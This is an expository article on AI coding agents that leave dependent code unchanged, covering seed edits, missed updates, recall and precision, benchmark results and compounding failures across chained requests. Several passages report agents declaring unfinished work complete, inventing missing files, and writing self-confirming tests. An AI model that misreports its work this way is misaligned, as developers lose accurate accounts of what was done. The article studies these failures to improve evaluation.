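# Incomplete changes by AI coding agents, and how type checkers, tests and linters reveal them

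## What a finished code change requires

An AI coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads and edits a software project's files, together called the repository, and runs commands on them until it reports that its task is done. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. A developer describes a bug or a desired change in ordinary language, and the agent returns a patch, which is a set of added, deleted and altered lines in those files.

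The parts of a program depend on one another, so an edit in one file can make another file incorrect. An incomplete change is a patch that correctly makes the requested edit but leaves out other edits that it requires. Human programmers make incomplete changes too. These changes are hard to review because a patch doesn't show which other lines should have changed.

### How a coding agent works

A language model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, framework or scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written from inside OpenAI, describes this process. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output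 to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how Claude Code typically handles a request to fix failing tests. It runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. Researchers call the full record of such steps a trajectory.

An agent's loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call, so the model itself decides when the work is done. According to Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering*, an ordinary run stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and the user then checks the result by hand. A developer can also write down a goal. A second model then checks whether the agent has met the goal each time it tries to stop, and sends it back to work if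 it hasn't. This check covers only what the developer included in the goal.

### The first edit and the edits it requires

The *seed edit* is the first edit, made where someone reported the fault or asked for the change. The term comes from *CodePlan* by Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues (2023), a system that plans chains of edits across a repository. In its example, the new version of a library for complex numbers returns a Complex object instead of a pair of numbers. A function named func in the user's project calls this library. Once a model has edited func to suit the new version, func returns a Complex object as well. But another file contains a *call site* of func, which is a place in the code that calls it. The call is in a function named process, which still reads the result as a pair. The project will not build until someone edits process too, and that edit can require others.

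A *dependent place* is any code, data, setting, test or document that relies on what the seed edit altered. *Change propagation* means updating every dependent place to be consistent with the seed edit. A *missed update* is a dependent place that needed changing but that the agent left unchanged.

The problem is older than language models. In *Towards rational and minimal change propagation in model evolution*, Dam and Ghose (2014) asked which secondary changes keep a software design model consistent after a primary change. They point out that an inconsistency usually has many possible repairs. Undoing the seed edit is one of them, and Bairi and colleagues describe how an automatic repair could do this. Suppose the seed edit alters a method that has to match a counterpart elsewhere. The build tool reports the error at the edited method because it has no record of which side was changed on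 purpose, and a model working only to clear the error restores the old version. The repository is then consistent but lacks the change the developer asked for.

### An invented example: from dollars to cents

In an invented example, a shop's software is written in Python, and most of its functions have annotations stating what type of value they take and return. One function returns an item's price as a decimal number of dollars, which can include fractions of a cent for goods sold by weight. The receipt page rounds each line and the total separately, so two pieces of cheese at $3.336 each appear as $3.34 and $3.34, with a total of $6.67. After a customer complains, the agent changes the function to return whole cents, in this case 334, and the lines now add up to the total.

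Twelve places depend on that function, and all twelve need a change.

| Dependent place | What happens if it stays as it was | In the agent's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt page | It prints 334 dollars for the cheese | Updated |
| Cart total | It shows a sum a hundred times too high | Updated |
| Tax | It adds a hundred times too much tax | Unchanged |
| Discount | A 5-dollar voucher takes off 5 cents | Unchanged |
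| Shipping threshold | Free shipping starts at 50 cents, where it used to start at 50 dollars | Unchanged |
| Monthly report script, without annotations | It overstates revenue a hundredfold | Unchanged |
| Plugin that finds the function by a name held in a string | It awards a hundred times too many loyalty points | Unchanged |
| Field in JSON, a text format for exchanging data, that browser code reads | The customer's browser displays 334 dollars | Unchanged |
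| Database column | New rows hold cents beside old rows that hold dollars | Unchanged |
| Configuration value (orders above 500 go to staff for a manual check) | Staff receive every order above 5 dollars | Unchanged |
| Test fixture, the sample data that a test uses | The test still expects dollars and fails | Updated |
| API document, which describes the function to other programmers | It gives the wrong unit | Unchanged |

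The agent updates the receipt page, the cart total and the fixture. It then reports success.

### Symptom fixes, missed updates and regressions

A change can fall short in three ways that people often run together. Each can happen without the other two, as variations on the shop show:

- A *symptom fix* removes the reported misbehaviour without removing its cause. The agent makes the receipt page add up the rounded lines, and the function goes on returning 3.336. Since the function's output is the same as before, no other place needs an edit and nothing breaks.
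- A missed update can stand alone as well. The agent switches the function to cents and updates everything except the API document. The cause of the complaint is gone and the shop works; the next programmer to read the document will get the unit wrong.
- A *regression* is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. The agent updates the function and all twelve places, and while rewriting the tax code it drops the exemption for books.

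They also overlap. Of the nine places the agent missed in the original example, all but the API document are also regressions, because the tax, the vouchers and the rest worked before the switch to cents.

A fix that treats only a symptom can look convincing. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. All 19 agents failed on twelve tasks that the developers had fixed by changing at most ten lines in a single file. The best agent found the right file in all twelve, but in ten it misjudged where to make the change or how broad it should be, for instance by patching the caller when the fault lay in the function called.

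One of the twelve tasks concerns matplotlib, a plotting library that doubles a figure's dots per inch for display on high-resolution screens. It saved the doubled value with the figure, so each save and reload doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers fixed this with three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent instead edited four files of display code to try to prevent the doubling. The agents' fixes for these tasks ran and passed the agents' own tests, and failed only the benchmark's tests. The 19 agents are old by now (the strongest ran on Claude Opus 4.5), so the case illustrates the error but is a poor guide to how often agents make it now.

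Benchmarks use two sets of tests to check that a change fixes the problem without breaking anything else. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and must pass after the change. *Pass-to-pass tests* already pass and must keep passing. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a report on a software repair agent, applies this split to 126 tasks that the agent did not solve. In 115 the patch left the fail-to-pass tests failing, and in 6 it broke a pass-to-pass test. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) sorts failures similarly, by whether a patch breaks existing tests and by how many of the agent's own new tests pass. Neither scheme separates missed updates from other failures. Any test that exercises the code that should have been updated can fail because of a missed update, but if no test exercises that code, the missed update goes undetected.

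The difference between making a requested change and preserving existing behaviour is clearest in migrations, where an agent moves a whole project to different underlying technology. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), most runs attempted the migration and broke something, while a few preserved the old behaviour by skipping the migration.

Published failure counts should be read with care because their labels group failures differently from these definitions. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with separate labels for a misdiagnosed cause, a partial fix (the agent updates the handling of JSON but not of XML, another data format) and a change that violates established behaviour. *BC-Bench* (2026) uses the label "incomplete fix" for both missed propagation steps and missed edge cases. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) has a category for missed requirements, which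 are parts of the specification that the agent did not implement. That category may leave out many missed updates because specifications often don't mention them, just as a complaint about a receipt is unlikely to mention the loyalty plugin.

### Update recall and precision

*Update recall* is the share of dependent places needing a change that the agent did change:

update recall = places that needed a change and got one ÷ all places that needed a change

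*Precision* is the share of the agent's edits that were needed:

precision = edits that were needed ÷ all edits the agent made

Excluding the seed edit, update recall in the shop is 3 of 12, or 25%, and precision is 3 of 3, or 100%. If the agent had also rewritten three functions unrelated to prices, precision would fall to 3 of 6, or 50%, and recall would stay at 25%. An agent that edited every file in the repository would reach full recall but very low precision. Recall counts a place as updated even if the agent got the edit wrong, for example by multiplying by 100 where it should have divided.

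*Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring* (Bellur, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case with the same recall as the invented one. Developers of Apache Flink, a data-processing system, had renamed the concept JoinHint to QueryHint, changing 24 named elements of the program across 39 files. They deliberately kept the old name in methods that outside code might call. The researchers gave the first rename to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and asked it to do the rest. It renamed 6 of the 24 elements and edited 4 of the 39 files. On ten other Flink renames, this time with dedicated renaming tools, the agent averaged 27% recall and 21% precision, so roughly four in five of its renames were ones the developers had not made.

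That study uses the developers' own commit (a saved set of changes) as the standard for a correct rename. Some of the extra renames may still have been defensible, and some of the missed ones would have left a working program with two names for one concept, which is untidy and confusing but breaks nothing. Developers are also an imperfect standard, since one of the 30 surveyed by the researchers admitted to relying on memory and leaving the old name in a few places.

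Precision is easier to automate. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, split each patch into units, which are blocks of changed lines that one can undo separately. They undo one unit at a time and rerun the benchmark's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. If a test now fails, the patch needed that unit. Their measure, *necessity precision*, follows directly:

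necessity precision = units whose removal makes a test fail ÷ all units in the patch

For units of program code on SWE-bench Verified, the 18 models averaged 0.887, and developers' own patches averaged 0.864 by the same procedure. Agents that solve a task on this benchmark therefore generally do not make more unneeded code edits than developers do, although the result depends on what the tests exercise. Goel and colleagues warn of this and treat the share of unneeded units as an upper bound on true excess. In the shop example, suppose an agent does correct the monthly report script, but no test runs it. Undoing the correction would make no test fail, so the measure would count a necessary propagated change as excess.

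A reviewer can start assessing precision from the patch itself, since it contains every edit to be judged. To measure recall, the reviewer needs a list of what should have changed. The developers' commit provided that list for the Flink rename, but for a new patch someone has to write it first.

### Type checkers, tests and linters

Three kinds of automatic check can expose missed updates. A *type checker* verifies that a program uses values consistently with their declared or inferred types. For example, it reports an error if a function that expects text is given a number. A *test suite* runs parts of the program and compares the results with expected ones. A *linter* reports code that matches patterns known to be wrong, risky or against a project's rules. Pylint, a linter for Python, flags unused imports and function calls that lack a required argument. Type checkers and linters are the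 main *static checks*, which analyse code without running it.

A check of this kind can also replace the model's own declaration as the signal to stop. After each round of edits, CodePlan runs a chosen check, such as a build, a type checker or a set of tests. Any errors become the starting points for the next round, and the process ends when the check finds none. How much a clean result proves depends on the check. Bairi and colleagues note that a function changed to return False instead of True still builds without error, and in the shop, an ordinary run of all three checks would not report the outdated API document.

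## How often agents leave dependent code unchanged, and why they stop

The Flink rename is a single case. Refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, allows a broader measurement because one requested change often reaches many files. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 170 refactoring tasks from commits to 70 open-source projects in seven programming languages. The developers' patches change 11.5 source files on average. One task, from NASA's F Prime flight software, moves the code from one large header file to a new entry point and changes 244 files. In SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, 86% of tasks change a single file.

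Experts rewrote each task description to state which components should change and which behaviour must stay the same. An agent solves a task if its patch passes every test. The researchers ran six models in two harnesses, with a limit of 300 steps and $10 per task. GPT-5.2 had the best result, solving 41.2% of tasks in the OpenHands harness. It solved 21.8% in the simpler mini-swe-agent, so the scores depend on the harness as well as the model.

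Shi and colleagues then counted the files in each patch by two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The agents' counts closely follow the developers' for changes of up to about five files but diverge for larger ones: 90% of the developers' patches change at most about 20 files, and 90% of the agents' patches at most about 10. The researchers conclude that the main failure is incomplete refactoring. They say agents often edit the core files correctly but don't update outlying call sites, configuration files, documents and test fixtures.

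### Do fewer files mean missed updates?

That conclusion is plausible, but file counts can't prove it, because two correct patches can change very different numbers of files. Suppose a refactoring moves a function that forty files import. A developer might update all forty imports, while an agent leaves a one-line alias at the old location so that the old imports still work. The agent's patch is arguably less tidy, but it is complete. An incomplete patch can also have the right file count, since an agent can edit every file that needs changing and still miss a call in one of them.

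The low scores are also weak evidence that agents habitually ignore dependent code, because a task that spans many files offers many chances to fail. If an agent without that habit handled each file correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would get every file right in a 12-file task about 42% of the time (0.93 to the power of 12), which is close to the best score on the benchmark.

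Failed runs also took more rounds than successful ones. Shi and colleagues describe agents that read files, edit them, fail a test, revert the edit and start again, without expanding their work to other files. Some of the small patches may therefore come from agents that got stuck rather than agents that treated the task as finished. The file counts cover only two models, and newer models have since replaced both.

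*GraphScent* (2026), a paper on finding relevant code, gives firmer evidence by comparing patches from Google's Gemma 4 models with the developers' own, file by file. The 31-billion-parameter model solved 35 of 72 single-file tasks (48.6%) but only 4 of 30 multi-file tasks (13.3%). In 22 of the 26 multi-file failures, the patch left out at least one file that the developers had changed. The same was true of 22 of 27 failures in a second run and 71 of 77 with a smaller Gemma model. The omission did not necessarily cause the failure, because some patches may have had other faults or followed a different but workable design.

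### Library upgrades

Upgrading a library is a common reason for scattered edits. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPBENCH, a benchmark built from 203 real upgrades that forced developers to change their own code. In one of them, a JavaScript project moves from version 8 to version 10 of glob, a library that finds files by pattern. The old code calls `glob.sync`, and the new version provides a separate function, `globSync`, so the import and the call both have to change. The agent receives only an instruction to upgrade, and hidden tests then check the result.

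The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades (49.3%). Claude Opus 4.8 completed at most 88. Luo and colleagues analysed all 1,262 failed runs from ten combinations and report that agents often update some affected files and miss others.

They also tried to remedy this with a skill, which is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The instructions were to read the library's migration guide, update affected code throughout the repository and test the result. Copilot CLI's total rose from 100 upgrades to 115 (15.0%), and Codex's rose from 99 to 105 (6.1%). The gains should have been larger if agents failed mainly because nobody had told them to look further, and even these gains may be partly due to the migration guides and the extra testing.

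### Changes across repositories

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models in this group of studies. Each of its 120 tasks is one bug fix or feature that requires changes in two or three repositories. For example, a task might add the same feature to the Go, Python and Ruby libraries of Sentry, an error-monitoring service. The agent can read and edit all the repositories in one workspace, and it solves the task only if every repository that needed a change passes its hidden tests.

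GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI solved the most tasks, 42.5%, while Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 35.0%. GPT-5.6-sol got at least one repository fully right in 83.3% of tasks. In 48 of its 69 failures, one repository passed all its fail-to-pass tests while another did not. It rarely broke existing behaviour, and about 91% of repositories still passed all their pass-to-pass tests.

Wang and colleagues read the records of the failed runs and sorted them by where the work broke down. These are the results for three of the seven combinations they tested:

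| How the run failed | GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI (69 failures) | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code (78 failures) | Gemini 3.8 Flash in Claude Code (107 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did not recognise that a repository needed a change | 38% | 26% | 37% |
| The agent recognised the change but did not make it | 3% | 6% | 52% |
| The agent edited every repository, but the result failed the tests | 59% | 68% | 10% |

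The agent made none of the needed changes in at least one repository in 41% of GPT-5.6-sol's failures and 32% of Claude Opus 5's. The share of failures with any missed update is higher, because the last row includes runs that fully fixed one repository but made only some of the needed changes in another.

That row also includes a different kind of mistake. In one task, the agent had two programs exchange the name of an error as plain text, although the request called for structured information. The agent changed the sender and the receiver consistently and wrote tests that also used plain text, so its tests passed even though the result was wrong.

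### Existing tests that break

Another approach is to count how often a patch breaks something that used to work. Yan and Kjolstad set 199 tasks, nearly all of them new features for Scorch, a framework for computing with large arrays of numbers. Many require changes to parts of its compiler that many other operations depend on. The existing tests run those operations on random inputs and compare the output with a trusted calculation.

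| Model | Tasks passed | Patches that broke an existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22.1% | 45.2% |

The rate ranges from 16.1% to 36.7% among the Claude and GPT models. Claude Opus 4.7 broke tests much less often than its predecessor. GPT-5.4 passed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex but broke existing tests more often.

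These rates probably overstate how much breakage would reach a reviewer in ordinary use, because the task descriptions told the agents not to run the test suite. Some ran tests anyway, but agents free to run them would presumably notice and repair some of the damage. A mistake in the shared compiler code itself can also break the same tests, so not every broken test points to a missed update.

### Nine Kubernetes bugs

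In April 2026, an engineer writing for CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on nine bugs in Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines. Contributors had already proposed fixes, but the model received only the bug reports. It worked in three set-ups: with a search index of the code, with a local copy of the code and ordinary command-line search, and with both. The engineer compared each patch with the contributors' fix and graded it from 0 to 4 on five aspects, including whether it made the change at all required call sites and dependent paths.

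The article names incomplete fixes as the biggest failure, but it doesn't publish the grades, so its only evidence is examples. In a bug about the order of container statuses, the agent with only the index corrected one sorting routine and missed another. In a Windows networking bug, the agent fixed the core fault in all three set-ups but left out required changes in `proxier.go`. In a storage bug, the agent found a partial fix already in the code in two of the set-ups, stopped there, and missed the other required change.

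Nine bugs and one grader are not enough to establish a rate. The timings do show that in most cases the agent stopped on its own before the time limit. Each session was limited to five minutes, and the average session took less than two and a half.

### Text search does not follow code relations

One possible reason agents stop early is that they look for dependent code mainly through text searches, which miss code that doesn't contain the search term. In the shop example, a search for the name of the price function would find the tax code that calls it and probably the plugin that holds the name in a string. It would miss the configuration value of 500, which contains no name, and the browser code, which contains only the name of the JSON field.

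*SWE-Explore*, a benchmark of code search, offers some support. It uses 848 bug reports and feature requests from 203 projects. For each one, a search method had to return a ranked list of relevant code, up to a fixed number of lines. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, simple keyword search did barely better than chance, because the words in a report such as "RuntimeWarning on Overflow" occur far more often in a project's documents and templates than in its source code. Coding agents did much better because they search step by step. CoSIL, a research system that treats the code as a network of connected parts, found a much larger share of the relevant lines than the general-purpose agents did.

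*How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) compares several ways of presenting a repository to an agent. None of them helped with project-wide replacements, because the index showed where something was defined but not every place it was used.

Text search can't fully explain why agents leave dependent code unchanged. Claude Code left most of the Flink elements unchanged in a rename, even though the old name was there in the text to find. In the Kubernetes networking bug, the agent left the same file out of its change with all three search methods.

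### The right file but not the right lines

An agent can also open the correct file but miss the relevant lines. In *SWE-Explore*, agents such as Claude Code and Codex were good at finding files but, The Decoder reports, covered only 14% to 19% of the relevant lines. The researchers then gave models controlled shares of the relevant code and asked them to repair it. On the easier tasks, repairs mostly failed when the model saw less than half of the relevant code, and succeeded much more often once the share rose from 50% to 75%. Adding irrelevant code did little harm.

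The researchers defined relevant lines largely as those that several successful runs had read before making the fix. Agents read many lines they don't need to edit, so the 14% to 19% figure isn't update recall and doesn't imply that agents miss four-fifths of the necessary edits. The fixed line limit also restricts how much any list can cover.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of missing information more directly in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They invented four software libraries, so that no model could know them from training. For each library, they wrote a migration from an old version to a new one, involving three files and 12 requirements. When the models had only a description of the task, none of the 154 trials met any requirement. When the prompt also contained the migration rules and the source files, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine.

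In further trials, the researchers withheld individual facts. Agents then failed at exactly the work that relied on the missing fact. When a fact was included, agents used it equally well whether it was near the edit or far from it in a long prompt. When something was missing, they often guessed a value or made up the missing file. Some models reported in every trial that they were blocked, and others never did. An agent that hasn't read some dependent code can therefore produce a patch that looks complete but is wrong.

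Even when the prompt contained all the rules, the agent's change failed at least one requirement in 87 of 300 trials.

### When the agent already has the right files

The blog post *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked* describes a small test of whether finding the relevant code is the main obstacle for agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to fix 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in Jenkins, a program of about two million lines that automates software builds. It fixed 12 when the prompt contained only the report from the bug tracker, and 13 when the prompt described the developers' change in full and named the exact files. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 also fixed 13 with the bug report alone.

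Two of the failures correspond to types from the previous section. One is a missed update. The task was to let users set an expiry date for access tokens. The model wrote the internal logic but didn't extend the web endpoint that receives the date, so the program ignored whatever date the user chose. The other is closer to a symptom fix. The task was to prevent users from deleting a build while it was running. The model added a check to one command, although the developers had put it in the `delete` method, which protects every route to deletion.

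The test shows that naming the files isn't always enough, but with 21 bugs and a difference of one, it is too small to show that naming them has no effect. This fits with the experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues, whose prompts supplied the rules of the change as well as the files. In Jenkins, the model lacked an understanding of which part of the program was responsible for what. The CNCF engineer similarly thought that better search changed which code the agent found but not how it reasoned about that code. When a bug report named the file, the function and the expected behaviour, all three set-ups scored well.

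### Stopping when the visible tests pass

Agents can take passing tests as a sign to stop. Wang and colleagues found runs of GPT-5.6-sol that ended after the tests passed in one repository, even though the agent had already identified unfinished work in another. In one task, the agent recognised that two related libraries of interface components, Base UI and Material UI, both needed a change. It fixed Base UI and its test set-up, then finished without changing Material UI.

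Agents can also leave dependent code unchanged within a single file. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a project that relied on names from Python 2, an obsolete version of the language. The developer defined replacements once for the whole module. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code rewrote only the uses inside the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests, but the agent's caused errors when the project later grew.

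An agent's own tests can also be falsely reassuring. Yan and Kjolstad found 19 failed runs by GPT-5.5 in which all the tests the agent wrote passed but an older test broke.

The best evidence that agents leave out work they are able to do comes from another experiment in *WideSWE*, which took 89 tasks and gave GPT-5.6-sol a separate run in each repository, with the same prompt as before. Among the repositories that had failed in the joint run, 60% of those the agent had left untouched succeeded in a separate run, compared with 9.4% of those it had edited. If the improvement came only from having a second attempt, the two rates should have been closer, although the edited repositories may also have held harder problems.

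Overall, separate runs completed 36.0% of the 89 tasks, against 40.4% for joint runs, and used about three times as many requests to the model. They completed more of the bug fixes (44.8%, against 34.5%) but fewer of the new features (31.7%, against 43.3%), apparently because an agent confined to one repository couldn't see how the related code worked. In one case the agent made wrong assumptions about the other repository and wrote code incompatible with it.

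This experiment made each job smaller and also gave agents less opportunity to stop early, so it doesn't isolate the effect of passing tests. Isolating it would require comparing agents doing the same work with and without visible tests. Individual runs show that agents sometimes stop once a test passes, but it is still unknown what share of missed updates this explains.

### Benchmarks made up of single-file fixes

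AI companies may also have, in effect, selected for local edits. Benchmark scores influence which models and harnesses developers keep, and on SWE-bench Verified an agent that never edited more than one file could in principle pass about 86% of the tasks. On such a benchmark, looking for dependent code in other files takes effort and seldom raises the score.

The benchmark's composition explains how agents could score highly while still missing updates. Leading agents were solving more than 75% of SWE-bench Verified when Shi and colleagues measured a best result of 41.2% on their wider tasks. The composition explains less well why agents stop. To test that explanation, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, some on single-file tasks and others on multi-file tasks, and compare their behavior, which none of these studies did.

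### Unneeded refactoring, and why editing more is not the remedy

Agents can also change far too much. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to remove three lines of unused code and produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files.

Such cases are not typical. The researchers examined 3,691 patches that agents had written for 128 Java bug reports and feature requests, none of which was mainly a request for refactoring. The agents refactored code in 21.4% of their patches, compared with 36.7% for developers. Developers averaged 1.75 refactorings per patch, and agents averaged 0.66. The 12 models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

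When the agents did refactor, their code was less likely to compile into a runnable program. The odds of compiling were 58% lower, after adjustment for task difficulty, model, patch size and other factors. This is a correlation, and some tasks may both invite refactoring and make compilation errors more likely for reasons that the adjustment missed. Refactoring had no clear relationship with whether the patch solved the issue.

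An unneeded edit can break other code. One task was to let Jackson, a Java library, update an existing object while reading data. Successful patches added a three-input version of a method and kept the two-input version, so code that depended on the old version didn't need to change. One agent instead added the third input to the existing method. Another part of the library required the two-input version, so the code no longer compiled.

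Tian and colleagues used two language models to assess the refactorings. One flagged an unnecessary or unsafe refactoring in 50% of the patches that contained refactorings, and the other in 71%. Refactorings that left call sites out of date counted as unsafe. When a model removed or repaired the faulty refactorings in patches that had not solved their issue, the share that compiled rose from 19.3% to 38.3%. Only 2.8% of these patches went on to pass all tests, so the cleanup seldom supplied what a patch was missing.

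*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) measures how often refactorings by language models may require changes to other code. In 38.5% of cases, the model changed something that other code might rely on, such as a method's inputs. Most of these changes broke no callers, and the largest numbers of broken callers were in a few files.

Telling agents to edit more would therefore be a poor remedy for missed updates, because each additional edit, even if needed, may act as a new seed edit with dependent places of its own. For six of the seven agents that Yan and Kjolstad tested, failed patches were typically longer than successful ones. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the median was 758 changed lines for failures and 485 for successes. This difference may arise because harder tasks need more code.

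In the ten further Flink renames, the agent missed necessary changes and also made unnecessary ones. A larger patch might have included more of the missing changes, but only by luck unless the agent also had a better way to find the code each rename affected.

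## What follows when unfinished work is reported as finished

In the shop example, nine of the twelve places that depend on the price function are still unchanged when the agent reports success. Suppose the owner believes it and asks for a chart of monthly revenue. The agent builds this on the monthly report script, so the chart also overstates revenue a hundredfold. Each sale also writes cents to a database column whose older rows hold dollars. Updating the nine places would have been enough on the first day, but a month later someone also has to work out which rows are in which unit and check everything built since.

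A more accurate report could have prevented this. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) separates whether work is finished from whether the agent describes it accurately. An agent can give an accurate report of unfinished work or an inaccurate report of finished work. The shop's owner is in trouble because the change is incomplete and the report doesn't show this.

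### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon measure how such mistakes affect later work. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change the developers made. A language model wrote each request's description from the tests the developers added with that change, and the agent never sees those tests.

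The agent edits the code and submits its work when it judges the request complete. A separate program then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. Whatever the result, the agent gets the next request in a new conversation, starting from the repository as the agent left it. Nobody tells it the test results or that the requests form a chain. Cuadron and Gupta call a request a *silent miss* if the agent submits it as complete but its hidden tests fail. The term covers more than missed updates, since it includes code that is simply wrong.

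The ten agents are ten models in the same simple harness. On average, they complete 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of the chains. A chain counts as complete if the repository passes every hidden test after request 20. The table gives averages over eight attempts at each chain.

| Model | Chains completed | Completed with no miss or regression on the way | Attempts with a regression at some point |
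|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

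Within the chains, the models complete 66% to 84% of individual requests. This is lower than 95% partly because a request counts as incomplete if a test still fails because of an earlier miss. Four of the models also ran a sample of chains in other harnesses, including Codex CLI, and completed no more of them.

The first failure in a chain can't come from an earlier one, because every earlier request had passed. In 44.4% of first failures, the agent broke at least one test that used to pass. In 38.5%, it broke only older behaviour and passed all the tests for the new request, so someone who ran just the new tests would have accepted the change.

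In 85% of the first failures with a regression, the broken tests included one from an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken its own work from a conversation it could no longer read. In one chain, GPT-5.6-sol had to change some decorators, which are wrappers that modify a Python function. It searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve, saw that the latest commit had just introduced the decorators, and decided it was free to redesign them. That commit was its own work on request 8, and two of that request's tests then failed.

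BOBA-Bench doesn't count missed updates separately. A language model sorted the failures by cause and put 7% in a similar category, where the new code works but the tested part of the program never reaches it. Other missed updates are probably among the regressions. A second model reran the failures that looked like faults in the benchmark and attributed 795 of the 4,787 total failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it, so the completion figures may be somewhat too low. The projects are also small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of their first chain.

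### How a small failure rate compounds

The earlier calculation for a 12-file task also applies to a chain of requests. If an agent gets each of 20 requests right 95% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of getting them all right is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds on 95% of requests would complete only about a third of 20-request chains without a failure. At 99%, it would complete 82% of them. To complete 90%, it would need a success rate of about 99.5%.

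Cuadron and Gupta make the same calculation with measured rates. For each model, *h* is the share of requests that produce a failure, counting only requests in chains with no earlier failure. It is about 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6% for Claude Opus 4.8. The formula (1 − *h*)²⁰ predicts that 56.8% and 28.7% of their chains, respectively, will have no failures. On the first attempt, the actual figures were 55.7% and 27.5%. The prediction was too high for all ten models, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points.

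The researchers estimated *h* from the same chains, so the close fit mainly shows that the rate stays fairly steady from the first request to the last, and doesn't mean that failures are independent.

The models tend to fail in the same places. On the first attempt, all ten failed 44 of the 280 chains, and all ten completed another 46. If the models had failed independently, there would have been fewer than one chain of each kind. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with an expected 5.4%.

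An agent's chance of completing a chain of requests without a failure depends on how the difficult requests are distributed, as well as on its average failure rate. Suppose that each chain has 20 requests, and that the agent never fails in half of the chains but has a 10% chance of failing each request in the other half. Its average failure rate is 5%, and it completes 56% of the chains without a failure. If every request had a 5% chance of failure, it would complete only 36%. A user therefore can't work out the risk for a particular project from an average success rate.

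Retrying also helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With a 51% chance of success each time, at least one of eight independent attempts would succeed 99.7% of the time, but in BOBA-Bench at least one of eight succeeded for 71% of chains.

Independence fails within a chain as well, because a mistake changes the code that the next request starts from.

### Who wrote the code, and whether anyone checked it

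Agents might do worse on chained tasks because their code is hard to build on even when it is correct, or because of mistakes that nobody caught. Cuadron and Gupta ran separate experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

To test whether it matters who wrote the existing code, the researchers gave each agent the same later request on two versions of a project. The earlier changes were written by the developers in one version and by the agent in the other, with the agent retrying until each change passed its hidden tests. Across eleven models, success on the agent's own code averaged 1 point lower than on the developers' code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests was therefore almost as good a base for further work as the developers' code.

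In an experiment on the effect of unnoticed mistakes, five models continued working after one. They failed 22% to 30% of the next requests, compared with 4% to 17% after a request that had passed. Each new request was scored only on its own tests, so the old mistake didn't automatically count as a second failure.

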